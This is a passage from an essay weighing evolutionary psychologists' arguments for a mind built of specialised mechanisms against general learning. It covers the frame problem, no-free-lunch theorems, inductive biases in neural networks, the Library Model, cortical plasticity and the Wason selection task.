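The argument shows that a successful animal needs some information it cannot get from its own experience, but not how much. Tooby and Cosmides could point to a long list of adaptive problems, but a problem supports the argument only if the animal cannot observe the consequences of its behavior, has no substitute signal to learn from, and still tends to behave adaptively. Incest avoidance is a good candidate. Choosing food is a weaker one, because an animal can learn a great deal about its mistakes from sickness and hunger.

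The argument also doesn't establish what form the information takes. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* reports a large survey in which people's choices between pairs of incest scenarios closely followed the genetic costs. The survey could not show whether an evolved mechanism or a cultural norm produced this pattern. Even if the cause is innate, it could be simple. Rats may need only a bias about which cues go with sickness, and monkeys may need only a readiness to learn to fear certain shapes. Incest avoidance could work through a reward that weakens for anyone familiar from early childhood. In each case, a general learning process could produce the rest of the behavior.

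The kin-detection theory requires more, since it needs a way to combine two cues into one judgement and apply that judgement to two different motives. That looks more like a specialised mechanism. But the only part of Hamilton's rule that a sister could not learn from experience is the weight of one half on her brother's gains. She could still use general learning to find out what he needs and what she would give up to provide it.

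## Combinatorial explosion and the frame problem

Even an animal with good criteria of success and all the inherited information it needs about hidden regularities has to find a good action among the many it could take. Tooby and Cosmides argued that a purely general learner could never do this, because the alternatives multiply too fast.

### A hundred acts a minute

Tooby and Cosmides imagined a person who can do only one of 100 things each minute, such as raising an arm or tossing a book. Two minutes allow 100² = 10,000 different sequences, and three minutes allow a million. An hour allows

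100⁶⁰ = 10¹²⁰

The number of possible sequences grows rapidly as they get longer, a problem called *combinatorial explosion*. A computer that had checked a billion billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have checked only about 4 × 10³⁵. Tooby and Cosmides saw the same difficulty in perception and learning, since infinitely many scenes could produce the same image on the retina, and infinitely many grammars fit any finite set of sentences. They concluded that a mind without built-in content to narrow the choice could not function.

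They used this argument against the idea that people became flexible by losing their instincts. Clay is flexible because it can take any shape, but an animal needs to do what suits its circumstances. It therefore needs a goal, a way to work out which action will reach the goal, and the ability to carry out that action. Removing instincts helps only with the ability to act.

That much is convincing, but the arithmetic applies equally to activities that evolution did not prepare anyone for. A chess player faces an astronomical number of possible sequences of moves, yet people learn to play well. Tooby and Cosmides proposed that specialised mechanisms pick out the relevant relationships in a situation, so that general mechanisms can work on them without being paralysed. This may be true, but it is hard to see how mechanisms for faces, food and kin would narrow down the moves in a chess game.

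### Three meanings of "frame problem"

Tooby and Cosmides also called this obstacle the frame problem, a term from artificial intelligence. The term has at least three meanings, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the others.

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the original frame problem in 1969, for programs that reason in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Suppose a program paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. It can deduce that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule specifies that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. A programmer can add that rule, but M actions and N properties require nearly M × N such rules,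 or almost 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Researchers later found workable ways to state a general default, that things stay as they are unless there is evidence of a change. *The Frame Problem* describes this version as more or less solved.

Philosophers came to use the term for a question about relevance. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Daniel Dennett told a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room listing the thousands it has decided to ignore until the bomb explodes.

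Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Hayes replied that Fodor did not know the frame problem "from a bunch of bananas". Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, quote both remarks and argue that Fodor set the standard too high by assuming that rational people use all the relevant evidence they have, which nobody does. In their example, someone making dinner for Granny remembers that she likes Italian food and chooses osso bucco, but forgets that she once complained about the quality of veal. Sperber and Wilson proposed that people start with whatever comes to mind most easily and go on for as long as the results seem worth the effort. This works because attention and memory already favour things that tend to matter, such as moving objects, sudden noises and faces.

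Tooby and Cosmides used the term even more broadly. They called any built-in structure that divides the world into categories, suggests actions and defines success a *frame*. The frame problem, in their sense, is that systems without enough specialised frames fail to solve real problems. They equated it with what linguists call the poverty of the stimulus. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) calls the broad philosophical objections that go by this name only "superficially related" to the original problem. The solution to the 1969 problem therefore does not answer Tooby and Cosmides, and the difficulty of solving it was never good evidence for their view.

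Fodor also drew the opposite conclusion to Tooby and Cosmides. *On Fodor's Problem* attributes to all three the argument that only a modular mind could do its computations in a reasonable time. Tooby and Cosmides inferred that the mind is full of specialised mechanisms. Fodor thought that anything a person knows might bear on what they should believe. He concluded that the systems that form beliefs cannot be modules, and he doubted that anyone could explain them computationally.

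### Why every learner needs a bias

Tooby and Cosmides's conclusion depends on the premise that a domain-general system has no guidance. They defined such a system as one without specific prior knowledge of any kind of problem. They wrote that a perfectly general system can contain only knowledge that is true in "any conceivable universe", and so can use only techniques that would work in every such universe.

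They were right that such a system could not learn. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which computer scientists proved in the 1990s, make the point precisely. Suppose a bird finds six kinds of berry, which it can rank by size, and each kind is either sweet or bitter. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible ways to label them. The bird has tried four kinds and found that the first and third are sweet and the fourth and sixth are bitter. Four possibilities remain:

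| Berry 2 | Berry 5 | All six in order of size | Changes along the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | Bitter | S S S B B B | 1 |
| Sweet | Sweet | S S S B S B | 3 |
| Bitter | Bitter | S B S B B B | 3 |
| Bitter | Sweet | S B S B S B | 5 |

If all 64 labellings were equally likely at the start, these four are equally likely now. Berries 2 and 5 are each sweet in two of them and bitter in the other two, so any guess about either berry has a 50% chance of being right. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the general result that, averaged over all possible ways to put things into two classes, every learner is right about exactly half of the cases it has not seen.

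Now suppose the bird expects as few changes along the row as possible. It will choose the first line of the table and predict that berry 2 is sweet and berry 5 bitter. This expectation is an inductive bias, but it contains no information about berries. It would work equally well for predicting which doses of a drug are harmful or which temperatures kill a seedling. It would fail in a world where properties alternated with size, so it does assume something about the world. But a bias can be useful in our world without being useful in every conceivable one, a possibility that Tooby and Cosmides's definition leaves out.

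### Biases that are both general and strong

Goldblum and colleagues measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones, but almost certainly not the results of a million coin tosses. Nearly all possible strings are like the coin tosses, and at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. The no-free-lunch theorem weights every possibility equally, so most of the worlds it covers have no pattern to learn.

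Goldblum and colleagues found that real data are different. They trained networks on a range of datasets and used the networks to compress the correct labels for most of those datasets far below their original size. They also found a general bias toward simplicity in the networks. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was much more likely to produce number sequences with short descriptions than complicated ones, and untrained language models with random weights had a similar bias.

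In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether a bias designed for one domain could help in another. Convolutional networks, designed for images, apply the same pattern detector at every position, so they can recognise a cat anywhere in a picture. The psychologist Gary Marcus has described this as innate knowledge. Buckner (2023), in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, replies that it is a general bias if it also helps with data that have nothing to do with space. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to convolutional networks. The networks were still biased towards the correct labels over random ones.

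A bias also need not rule anything out. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls a preference that the data can override a *soft inductive bias*. His main example fits a curve to points by adding up powers of x, with a weight wⱼ on each power xʲ. Training minimises

error on the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², where γ > 1

The second term penalises higher powers more heavily. Suppose the points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and γ is 2. The line y = x passes through all three and has a penalty of 2 × 1² = 2. The curve y = x³ − 3x² + 3x also passes through all three, but its penalty is 2 × 3² + 4 × 3² + 8 × 1² = 62. At x = 3 the line predicts 3 and the curve predicts 9. The penalty strongly favours the line, but if further points followed the curve, the line's errors would soon outweigh that advantage. In Wilson's tests, a flexible curve with such a penalty matched or outperformed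 both a rigid curve and an unpenalised flexible one, on both small and large datasets.

Learning can even replace a bias that engineers used to build in. Wilson reports that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can learn to treat objects in different positions more consistently than convolutional networks do, although their design doesn't require it.

This still leaves some assumptions, because what counts as simple depends on the terms a learner starts with. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to mean, roughly, green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, and a learner whose basic vocabulary contained "grue" would find "all emeralds are grue" the simpler rule. A neural network's starting vocabulary comes from its architecture and how engineers encode its data. A general learner's starting terms therefore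 need to fit the world to some degree, but the fit can be loose, and the same terms can serve many subjects.

### How many examples a learner needs

If a learner favours short descriptions, a huge number of alternatives is much less of a problem than it seems. Wilson and Goldblum and colleagues both use a bound of this form:

R ≤ R̂ + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here R̂ is a rule's error rate on n independent training examples, R is its expected error rate on new examples of the same kind, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and does not contain the number of possible rules.

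For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.06. A rule that is wrong 2% of the time in training will probably be wrong at most 8% of the time on new cases. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, or about 10³⁰¹, far more than the 10¹²⁰ sequences in an hour of action. Yet if a rule of this length fits 100,000 examples well, it is unlikely to do so by luck. With only 1,000 examples, the square root is about 0.59, and the guarantee is almost worthless.

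### How training avoids listing the alternatives

The bound does not explain how a learner finds a good rule. Testing every candidate would take too long, as Tooby and Cosmides said, but gradient descent does not do this. Even if each weight had only two possible values, there would be 2^1,000,000,000 possible networks with a billion weights. Training evaluates one of them at a time, and a single backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as making the prediction, gives the slope of the error with respect to every weight.

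Following slopes helps only if they lead somewhere useful. Tooby and Cosmides described successes as tiny islands in a sea of failure, and if all failures were equally bad, there would be no slope to follow. But prediction loss reflects partial improvement. If the network raises its probability for the right word from 0.01 to 0.02, its loss falls by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, even though its best guess is probably still wrong. Small improvements are not guaranteed to lead to a good network. Experiments showed that they often do, which nobody could have established in 1992 by counting alternatives.

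A trained network also avoids the explosion when it acts. A network choosing among 100 acts each minute would score all 100 and pick one, which adds up to 6,000 scores in an hour. Similarly, a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different answers of 1,000 tokens, but it needs only 100 million scores to write one. Usually a few tokens receive most of the probability, so a program can look further ahead by comparing several promising continuations and ignoring the rest. Tooby and Cosmides wrote that any workable mind must exclude most possibilities without fully considering them; trained networks do this too, but they learn which possibilities to exclude.

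A transformer also learns to judge relevance. As it processes each token, it calculates how strongly every earlier token should influence the result, and training adjusts this calculation. Unlike Dennett's third robot, it does not have to prove that something is irrelevant before ignoring it. It can still give too much weight to a distraction or miss an important detail, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some researchers think the frame problem arises for neural networks as well. But people also miss important details, as Sperber and Wilson pointed out, so intelligence cannot require perfect judgement of relevance.

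### The failures of early AI and "The Bitter Lesson"

Tooby and Cosmides cited the artificial intelligence of their day as evidence for their argument. Programmers had been surprised by how hard it was to make machines see, tie shoelaces or move a few blocks around, and had to supply a great deal of knowledge about each task. Even getting a machine to pick up soda cans at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was difficult. Tooby and Cosmides took these programs to show that learning requires a lot of innate structure.

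But most of these programs learned very little. As Dennett explained, AI researchers often set learning aside and tried to install everything an adult would know. Their difficulties showed that everyday tasks require a lot of knowledge, but not that a machine couldn't learn it. The neural networks of the time did learn, so their failures, such as those with the English past tense, were better evidence against general-purpose learning, though the networks were tiny by present standards.

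The history of AI since then has mostly gone the other way. The AI researcher Rich Sutton reviewed 70 years of the field in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". According to Buckner, Sutton concluded that using more computation matters most in the long run, and that the specialised knowledge researchers programmed into their systems was irrelevant or even got in the way. Buckner prefers a moderate reading of this lesson, that good structure lets a system improve as it gets more computation. Some readers take the lesson to mean that structure does not matter at all, but the no-free-lunch theorems rule that out.

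By late 2026, agents built on language models often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. By Tooby and Cosmides's count, an eight-hour day contains 100⁴⁸⁰ = 10⁹⁶⁰ possible sequences of action. The agents can still act, partly because they don't have to choose a whole day's actions in advance. They run a command, read the result and then decide what to do next, as an animal can. This is strong evidence against the claim that combinatorial explosion stops any system without built-in, specialised content, but weaker evidence about a learner that has only its own experience to learn from, because the agents learned from an enormous record of what people had already found worth doing.

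### What learning from data costs

Data can take the place of built-in knowledge, but only in large amounts. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that neural networks succeed by fitting so many examples that most new cases fall between those in the training data. They describe a face-recognition network that trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, whereas a person knows about 5,000 faces. Such a network performs much worse outside the range of its examples. If its training images left out East Asian faces, for instance, it would be worse at telling them apart.

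Language models need even more data. Someone reading five tokens a second without stopping would take more than 6,000 years to read a trillion tokens, and current models train on many trillions. An animal learning about predators can also be killed by a mistake, a risk the network doesn't face in training.

Hasson and colleagues describe evolution as another blind fitting process that works over generations. Evolution can therefore do some of the fitting before an individual starts learning. In Wilson's version of the bound, K counts only the bits that the learner's architecture does not already supply, so inherited structure could reduce the number of examples needed. If inheritance provided 900 of the 1,000 bits in the earlier example, the same guarantee would need about 10,000 examples instead of 100,000.

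The bound does not determine which bits evolution should supply. Dennett agreed that nothing could learn from a completely blank start, but thought hardly any particular piece of knowledge has to be innate. The best candidates for innate knowledge are those for which examples are rare, slow to arrive or dangerous to collect.

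## Specialised mechanisms versus specialised knowledge

If evolution supplied some lessons in advance, it could have built a separate mechanism for each problem or given a few general mechanisms information about many problems. Cosmides and Tooby argued for separate mechanisms on the grounds that different problems have incompatible standards of success and that adding specialised mechanisms to a general mind has advantages.

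### Why a taste for food cannot choose a mate

Cosmides and Tooby wrote in 1994 that a woman who judged men by her taste in food "would choose a very strange mate indeed". In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2001), they imagined an engineer designing a model woman whose only standards are those for choosing nutritious food. She would choose a goat cheese pizza or a giant chocolate bar as her mate. Standards for food and for mates are *incommensurable*, because no amount of nutritional value makes something a good father. As in the error argument, Cosmides and Tooby concluded that each such set of standards needs its own evolved program, and they put the number of sets in the hundreds or perhaps thousands.

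The reply is again that one mechanism can apply several sets of standards. Suppose a mind scores each option by multiplying each of its qualities by a weight and adding the results, then picks the option with the highest score. It could use the same procedure to choose food, with weights that favour sweetness and penalise bitterness, and to choose mates, with weights that favour health and kindness.

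The philosopher David Buller, in *Evolutionary Psychology: A Critique*, made a similar reply with an example about imitation. A girl who watches her parents pick plump, juicy peaches learns to do the same. When she later needs a mate, she does not look for a plump, juicy man, because she now copies how other women choose men. The example shows only that one mechanism can produce different behaviour from different inputs. It does not explain how those women came by good standards, which Tooby and Cosmides required of any theory that relies on copying, but Buller was not defending imitation as the true explanation.

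### Whether extra specialists always help

The second argument is about dominance. In 1992 Tooby and Cosmides claimed that a purely general mind does worse than one that also has specialised techniques. If a mind can use a specialist wherever the specialist does better, and general reasoning everywhere else, its performance on each problem is

max(general, specialised) ≥ general

This holds if specialists cost nothing and the mind always knows when to use them. Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, objected that selection also depends on how much the environment varies, what different mistakes cost and how expensive an ability is to build. A simple model shows how these factors interact. Suppose an animal meets a problem N times in its life. A specialist improves on general learning by b each time the world matches its assumptions, which happens with probability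 q, and does worse by h otherwise. If k is the cost of building and running it, its net value is

N[qb − (1 − q)h] − k

Let N = 10, b = 1, h = 2 and k = 3. If the assumptions hold 90% of the time, the specialist is worth 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) − 3 = 4. If they hold 70% of the time, it is worth 10 × (0.7 − 0.6) − 3 = −2, and selection would remove it. The break-even point is about 77%.

Woodward and Cowie cited evidence that early humans lived through highly unstable climates and social conditions, which would have favoured quick learning. But some problems stay the same when the climate changes. Full siblings share half their genes in any climate, so a mechanism specialised for dealing with siblings could still be an advantage.

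A mind with many specialised mechanisms also needs a way to choose between them when they conflict. If ripe fruit is hanging above a sleeping lion, a mechanism for finding food would prompt a person to approach, and one for avoiding predators would prompt them to leave. Woodward and Cowie considered two ways to settle such conflicts. A fixed ranking of mechanisms would be too rigid for the variety of decisions people make. The alternative is a system that judges which of the mechanisms' outputs matter, decides what outcome is desirable and works out how to achieve it. That system would be a general reasoner and would face the frame problem that specialised mechanisms were supposed to avoid. This is a serious objection to the view that the mind has only specialised mechanisms. It is a weaker objection to the view that the mind also has general ones, since choosing among ten outputs is easier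 than considering everything one knows.

### The Library Model

The dominance argument has another gap, because it compares a mixed mind with a general mind that starts with no knowledge. In 1998 Samuels described and named an alternative, the Library Model, in which vision and other perceptual systems may be specialised but general processes handle reasoning and belief formation. These processes draw on innate bodies of information about particular subjects, such as physical objects, numbers or other minds. Like books in a library, this information has no effect until the general processes use it.

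Samuels argued that Cosmides and Tooby's arguments give no reason to prefer specialised mechanisms to such a library. They had written that when two problems have different solutions, a single solution will be worse than two specialised ones. If a "solution" can be a body of information, two books and one reader satisfy this principle. If it has to be a mechanism, the principle is plausible only for general mechanisms that treat every problem alike, and a reader with the right books does not. The arguments that a general mind could not survive at all have the same weakness:

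| Argument | What an uninformed learner lacks | What the library could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Success differs between problems | A standard for each problem | Sex with siblings is a mistake, but helping them often is not |
| Some regularities are unobservable | The right weight on a relative's gains | Hamilton's rule, or a rough version of it |
| Possibilities multiply | Guidance on what to consider | A few promising options for each kind of problem |

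The model has trouble explaining motivation. Samuels defined innate knowledge as representations that can be true or false, but as Cosmides and Tooby had stressed, such knowledge alone does not determine what to do. The library therefore needs evolved motives, like those in Chiappe and MacDonald's theory, as well as facts. With that addition, it remains a real alternative to many specialised mechanisms.

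Part of the dispute comes from the word "mechanism". Cosmides and Tooby compared modules both to dedicated minicomputers and to subroutines in a program. Samuels pointed out that these are different claims, since one ordinary computer can run both a word processor and Tetris. A mind could therefore have specialised hardware, specialised programs on general hardware, or specialised data for general programs.

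Programs and data can also be hard to tell apart. Cosmides and Tooby gave the example of a banana, which looks yellow both at noon and at sunset because the visual system corrects for changes in natural light. The correction fails under the sodium lamps in some car parks, where red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown. An engineer could reproduce this behaviour with a formula designed for daylight, or with a general formula and a table of daylight colours. Wheeler and Atkinson doubted that a system possesses information that is only implicit in how it works.

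### Evidence that fits both models

Research on *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, shows how hard it is to test one model against the other. In a standard task, Sally puts a marble in one place and leaves, and Anne then moves it. The participant has to say where Sally will look for it. Most four-year-olds answer correctly. Samuels cited studies in which autistic adolescents and adults had considerable difficulty with such tasks, even when their IQs were in the normal range. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, usually passed, although their average IQs were in the 50s and 60s.

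One explanation is that autism impairs a specialised mechanism that Williams syndrome spares. But an impaired body of information would produce the same pattern. People with Williams syndrome also failed some harder tasks about other minds, and Samuels listed three explanations that fit equally well:

- They have a specialised mechanism that is only partly intact.
- Their specialised mechanism is intact, but the harder tasks also need general reasoning, which is weaker.
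- Their information about minds is intact, but the general reasoning that uses it is weaker.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers objected that if autistic people only lacked information, teachers could supply it. Samuels replied that a particular region of the brain might store this information, and that if the region were damaged, the brain couldn't store what the teachers taught. This reply rescues the Library Model but weakens it, because a region that can store only one kind of information is itself a specialised part. Carruthers also argued that a general process would be slow if it had to search so much information. Samuels answered that chess experts use a great deal of knowledge quickly, and nobody thinks they have an innate chess module.

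Wheeler and Atkinson looked to robots for evidence about speed. Shakey, an early robot that moved blocks between rooms, combined a general planning program with built-in information about its surroundings. Its success shows that such a design can work, but the robot was very slow and its surroundings hardly changed. Rodney Brooks's later robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had separate layers for behaviours such as avoiding obstacles and exploring. They coped in real time with ordinary, changing surroundings, and one collected soft-drink cans. Wheeler and Atkinson took this as some evidence that selection would have favoured special-purpose mechanisms. The comparison is weak because the robots also differed in other ways. Shakey built a detailed logical model of its world before acting, which could explain its slowness.

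### What counts as one problem

Counting the mechanisms a mind needs requires knowing where one problem ends and the next begins. Wheeler and Atkinson found at least five meanings of "domain" in a single published definition, including a body of information, a mechanism and a behavioural response. They proposed defining a domain as an adaptive problem or a set of suitably related adaptive problems.

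Wheeler and Atkinson also found it hard to tell, under this definition, whether a solution is general or specialised. A crab's hard shell protects it from predators that cut with pincers and from predators that crush. The shell is a fairly general solution if these are two problems, but a specialised one if they are both part of the single problem of surviving attacks. They could find no principled reason to prefer either description.

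Mental tasks are just as hard to separate. Woodward and Cowie gave the example of judging how many things are in view. This requires picking out objects, which requires detecting edges and depth. Depth perception combines several mechanisms, and its results are useful for other tasks too. The number of problems therefore depends on how finely one describes them, so a list of hundreds of problems is not evidence for hundreds of mechanisms. The distinction between general and specialised mechanisms is still useful once people agree on a level of description.

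### Old parts with new uses

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro and the psychologist William Epstein argued in 1998 that evolution often puts an existing ability to a new use. An animal whose eyes are good at spotting predators does not need new eyes to find its relatives. A mechanism reused often enough could become general. Wheeler and Atkinson replied that one or two extra uses would not make a mechanism general in any interesting sense. They added that Tooby and Cosmides were attacking mechanisms that were general by design, whatever their history.

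In *Evolutionizing the Cognitive Sciences*, Tooby and Cosmides (1998) replied to Shapiro and Epstein by repeating that different problems need different computations and that general methods sacrifice efficiency. Shapiro and Epstein had compared a general mechanism to a screwdriver, which can both insert and remove a screw. Tooby and Cosmides objected that this leaves out whatever determines which way to turn the screwdriver, which must distinguish between the two tasks. They were right, but a single piece of information about the goal could be enough to distinguish them.

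Buller, and Woodward and Cowie, suggested a different way the brain could get specialised parts. The developing brain forms many connections and then prunes them, and Buller argued that experience largely determines which ones survive. Infants seem to prefer any three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and do not prefer real faces to them. This small bias is innate, but it is neither a face-recognition mechanism nor a body of knowledge about faces. It gives infants a lot of practice with faces, and a specialised system for recognising them gradually develops.

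Buller concluded that the adaptation is the brain's ability to develop specialised parts, not the parts themselves. He compared these parts to antibodies, which the immune system makes in response to the germs it encounters. The comparison goes too far for faces. Nearly every infant grows up among them, so selection could have favoured the early bias because it reliably leads to good face recognition.

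### How the thesis changed

Cosmides and Tooby's position was always more complex than one mechanism for each problem. In 1994 they required specialised mechanisms that have "domain-specific procedures, or operate over domain-specific representations, or both". Wheeler and Atkinson noticed that the second option allows general procedures that use specialised information. In their reply to Shapiro and Epstein, Tooby and Cosmides compared the mind to the body, where nearly all cells share some processes but only some cells carry oxygen. They had already proposed a fairly general mechanism for judging how often things happen.

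By 2001, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby were trying to explain human flexibility. They distinguished *dedicated intelligence*, which solves a fixed set of problems, from *improvisational intelligence*, which finds solutions to new ones. Their example of improvisational intelligence was a !Kung San hunter in southern Africa who poisons arrows with the larvae of a local beetle. Natural selection cannot have built a mechanism for this method, because the method depends on facts that are true only in certain places.

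Cosmides and Tooby proposed that improvisation comes from bundling many specialised programs together. Each program recognises only familiar categories, but a situation can combine those categories in a new way. The same man can be a heavy object, an animal, somebody's son and a person with beliefs. General methods of inference can work safely within this bundle because the specialised programs limit what they consider. But bundling also creates new combinations. With 30 categories, there are 4,060 ways to choose three, and some mechanism has to select which are worth pursuing.

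The mind also has to keep track of where its information applies. Mushrooms that are edible here may look the same as deadly ones three miles away. Cosmides and Tooby used the term *scope syntax* for a system that labels information with such limits. It would also let a person imagine a baby reaching for a knife without believing it had happened. They described scope syntax as a set of evolved adaptations, but the same labels would work for mushrooms, knives and other people's beliefs, which would make much of the system domain-general. Cosmides and Tooby acknowledged that nobody yet had a full account of improvisational intelligence.

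In 2006, Barrett and Kurzban weakened the thesis by requiring functional specialisation but not encapsulation. Egeland points out in *Making sense of the modularity debate* (2024) that they still expected every module to be domain-specific, because a specialised system can process only certain types or formats of information. This makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative. An adding mechanism accepts only numbers, yet it can add up sheep, debts or days. If a restriction on format is enough to make a mechanism domain-specific, even general association could qualify as a module for events that occur together.

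In 2022 David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz proposed that evolutionary psychologists abandon the word "modularity". They thought evolutionary psychologists and their critics were describing the mind at different levels. Critics pictured a central agent that cannot see inside its modules, while evolutionary psychologists meant only that the mind consists of mechanisms with functions. In that latter sense, Pietraszewski and Wertz wrote, massive modularity is "boringly axiomatic" and follows from natural selection.

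Egeland agrees that confusion about levels has caused trouble, but argues that a real disagreement remains about whether any evolved mechanisms are domain-general. Darwin's theory does not settle it. A simplified form of the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait, is

Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) / w̄

Here zᵢ is an individual's trait value, wᵢ is its fitness and w̄ is the average fitness. The average value of the trait rises if individuals with more of it tend to have higher fitness. With a few further assumptions, one can derive Hamilton's rule from this equation, but not the claim that minds consist of domain-specific mechanisms. The trait could just as well be the speed of a general learning process. Egeland suggests that people say which of Fodor's features they mean by "module" and derive testable predictions. For example, the two sides might make different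 predictions about whether people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others.

### The brain as a universal learner

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) presents nearly the opposite view. It proposes that people learn all significant mental procedures, and that the innate parts are the learning and reward machinery, a rough layout of the brain and a small library of simple circuits. On this view, the specialised regions of an adult brain develop mostly through learning.

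Cannell cited several findings about the *cortex*, the brain's folded outer layer. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers rerouted nerve pathways from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. The region developed features typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans showed that they process these echoes largely in what is normally visual cortex. Other blind people have learned a crude form of sight using a device that converts images into patterns on the tongue. Woodward and Cowie added that deaf people use auditory cortex for sign language.

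These findings are strong evidence that the same region can learn very different tasks, but weaker evidence that it has no innate preferences, since the rerouted ferrets saw less well than normal ferrets. Specialised regions also appear in much the same places across people, and damage to some of them causes specific problems, such as an inability to recognise faces, from which people may never fully recover. Similar layouts and experiences could explain the consistent locations. But many newborn mammals can walk and follow their mothers within hours, which leaves little time for learning. Much of the machinery for such behaviour is outside the cortex, so Cannell's best evidence does not apply to it.

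Cannell also argued that the genome has little room for complicated innate programs. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold about 6 billion bits at two bits each. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between about 100 billion neurons. Specifying the target of each connection separately would take about 37 bits per connection, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in total, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome therefore cannot specify every connection individually. It could still encode many compact biases or programs, since a thousand of them at 10,000 bits each would fill less than 0.2% of it. Woodward and Cowie considered a similar argument, which compares the number of genes with the number of connections, and found it "suggestive but not decisive".

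## Reasoning about cheaters as a test case

The genome has room for many compact evolved mechanisms, so only experiments can establish whether people have a particular one. The best-known experimental evidence for an evolved reasoning mechanism comes from a card puzzle, which Cosmides used to argue that people have a specialised ability to detect cheaters. Researchers have since given similar puzzles to language models.

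### Four cards and a rule

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the puzzle now known as the Wason selection task in 1966. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to decide which cards you must turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other.

The answer is D and 7. The D might not have a 3 on its back, and the 7 might have a D. The 3 doesn't matter, because the rule allows other letters to be paired with a 3. In general, only a case of P without Q can break a rule of the form "if P, then Q", so the right cards are P and not-Q. Most people choose the D, but many then choose the 3 instead of the 7. Usually, fewer than 10% of people get the answer right.

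Now suppose the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The right cards are again P and not-Q (beer and 16), but this time about three-quarters of people choose them. Psychologists call such a difference a *content effect*.

### Cassava root and tattoos

In the 1980s, the usual explanation was familiarity. People have come across underage drinkers, so they easily think of a case that breaks the rule. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, proposed instead that people have evolved mechanisms for reasoning about *social contracts*, in which someone must give something up or meet some other requirement to receive a benefit. Such cooperation cannot evolve unless individuals can detect cheaters, who take the benefit without meeting the requirement. The theory therefore predicts that people will check anyone who took the benefit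 and anyone who did not meet the requirement. In the drinking problem, these happen to be the logically correct cards.

To rule out familiarity, Cosmides invented strange rules. One was that any man who eats cassava root must have a facial tattoo. In one story, cassava was a rationed benefit that men had to earn. Another story made the rule a mere description by suggesting that tattooed men lived in a different place and ate what was available there.

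Cosmides also reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." The logical answer is now to check the man with a tattoo and the man who is not eating cassava root, but neither can be a cheater. Someone looking for cheaters would check the man without a tattoo and the man eating cassava root. That answer, not-P and Q, is very rare in other versions of the puzzle.

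Each of the four experiments had 24 Harvard students. In each cell, the first figure is for a social law and the second is for a private exchange.

| Type of problem | Chose P and not-Q (original order) | Chose not-P and Q (reversed order) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar social contract | 75%, 71% | 67%, 75% |
| Unfamiliar description | 21%, 25% | 4%, 0% |
| Abstract rule | 25%, 29% | 0%, 0% |
| Familiar description, about travel | 46%, 38% | 0%, 0% |

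Only one of the 48 students who saw a reversed contract gave the logical answer. This is strong evidence that social contracts do not simply make people more logical, and that people do not need to remember a similar case.

The reversed problem is weaker evidence for a specialised mechanism. Cosmides suggested that people silently add a "may" to the rule, reading it as "a man with a tattoo may eat cassava root". Strictly speaking, nobody can break that rule, because it does not forbid anyone else to eat the root. The students must therefore have used the story to work out that cassava root was only for men with tattoos. Either a specialised mechanism or a general ability to understand stories and laws could do this.

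### Permission, relevance and logic

Cosmides and Tooby (2015) wrote that the many rival explanations all assume people have a powerful general ability to think and learn. But a general ability could produce specialised ways of reasoning. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn *pragmatic reasoning schemas*, sets of rules for common situations such as asking permission. Two rules in their permission schema pick out the right cards: anyone who takes the action must have met the precondition, and anyone who has not met it must not take the action.

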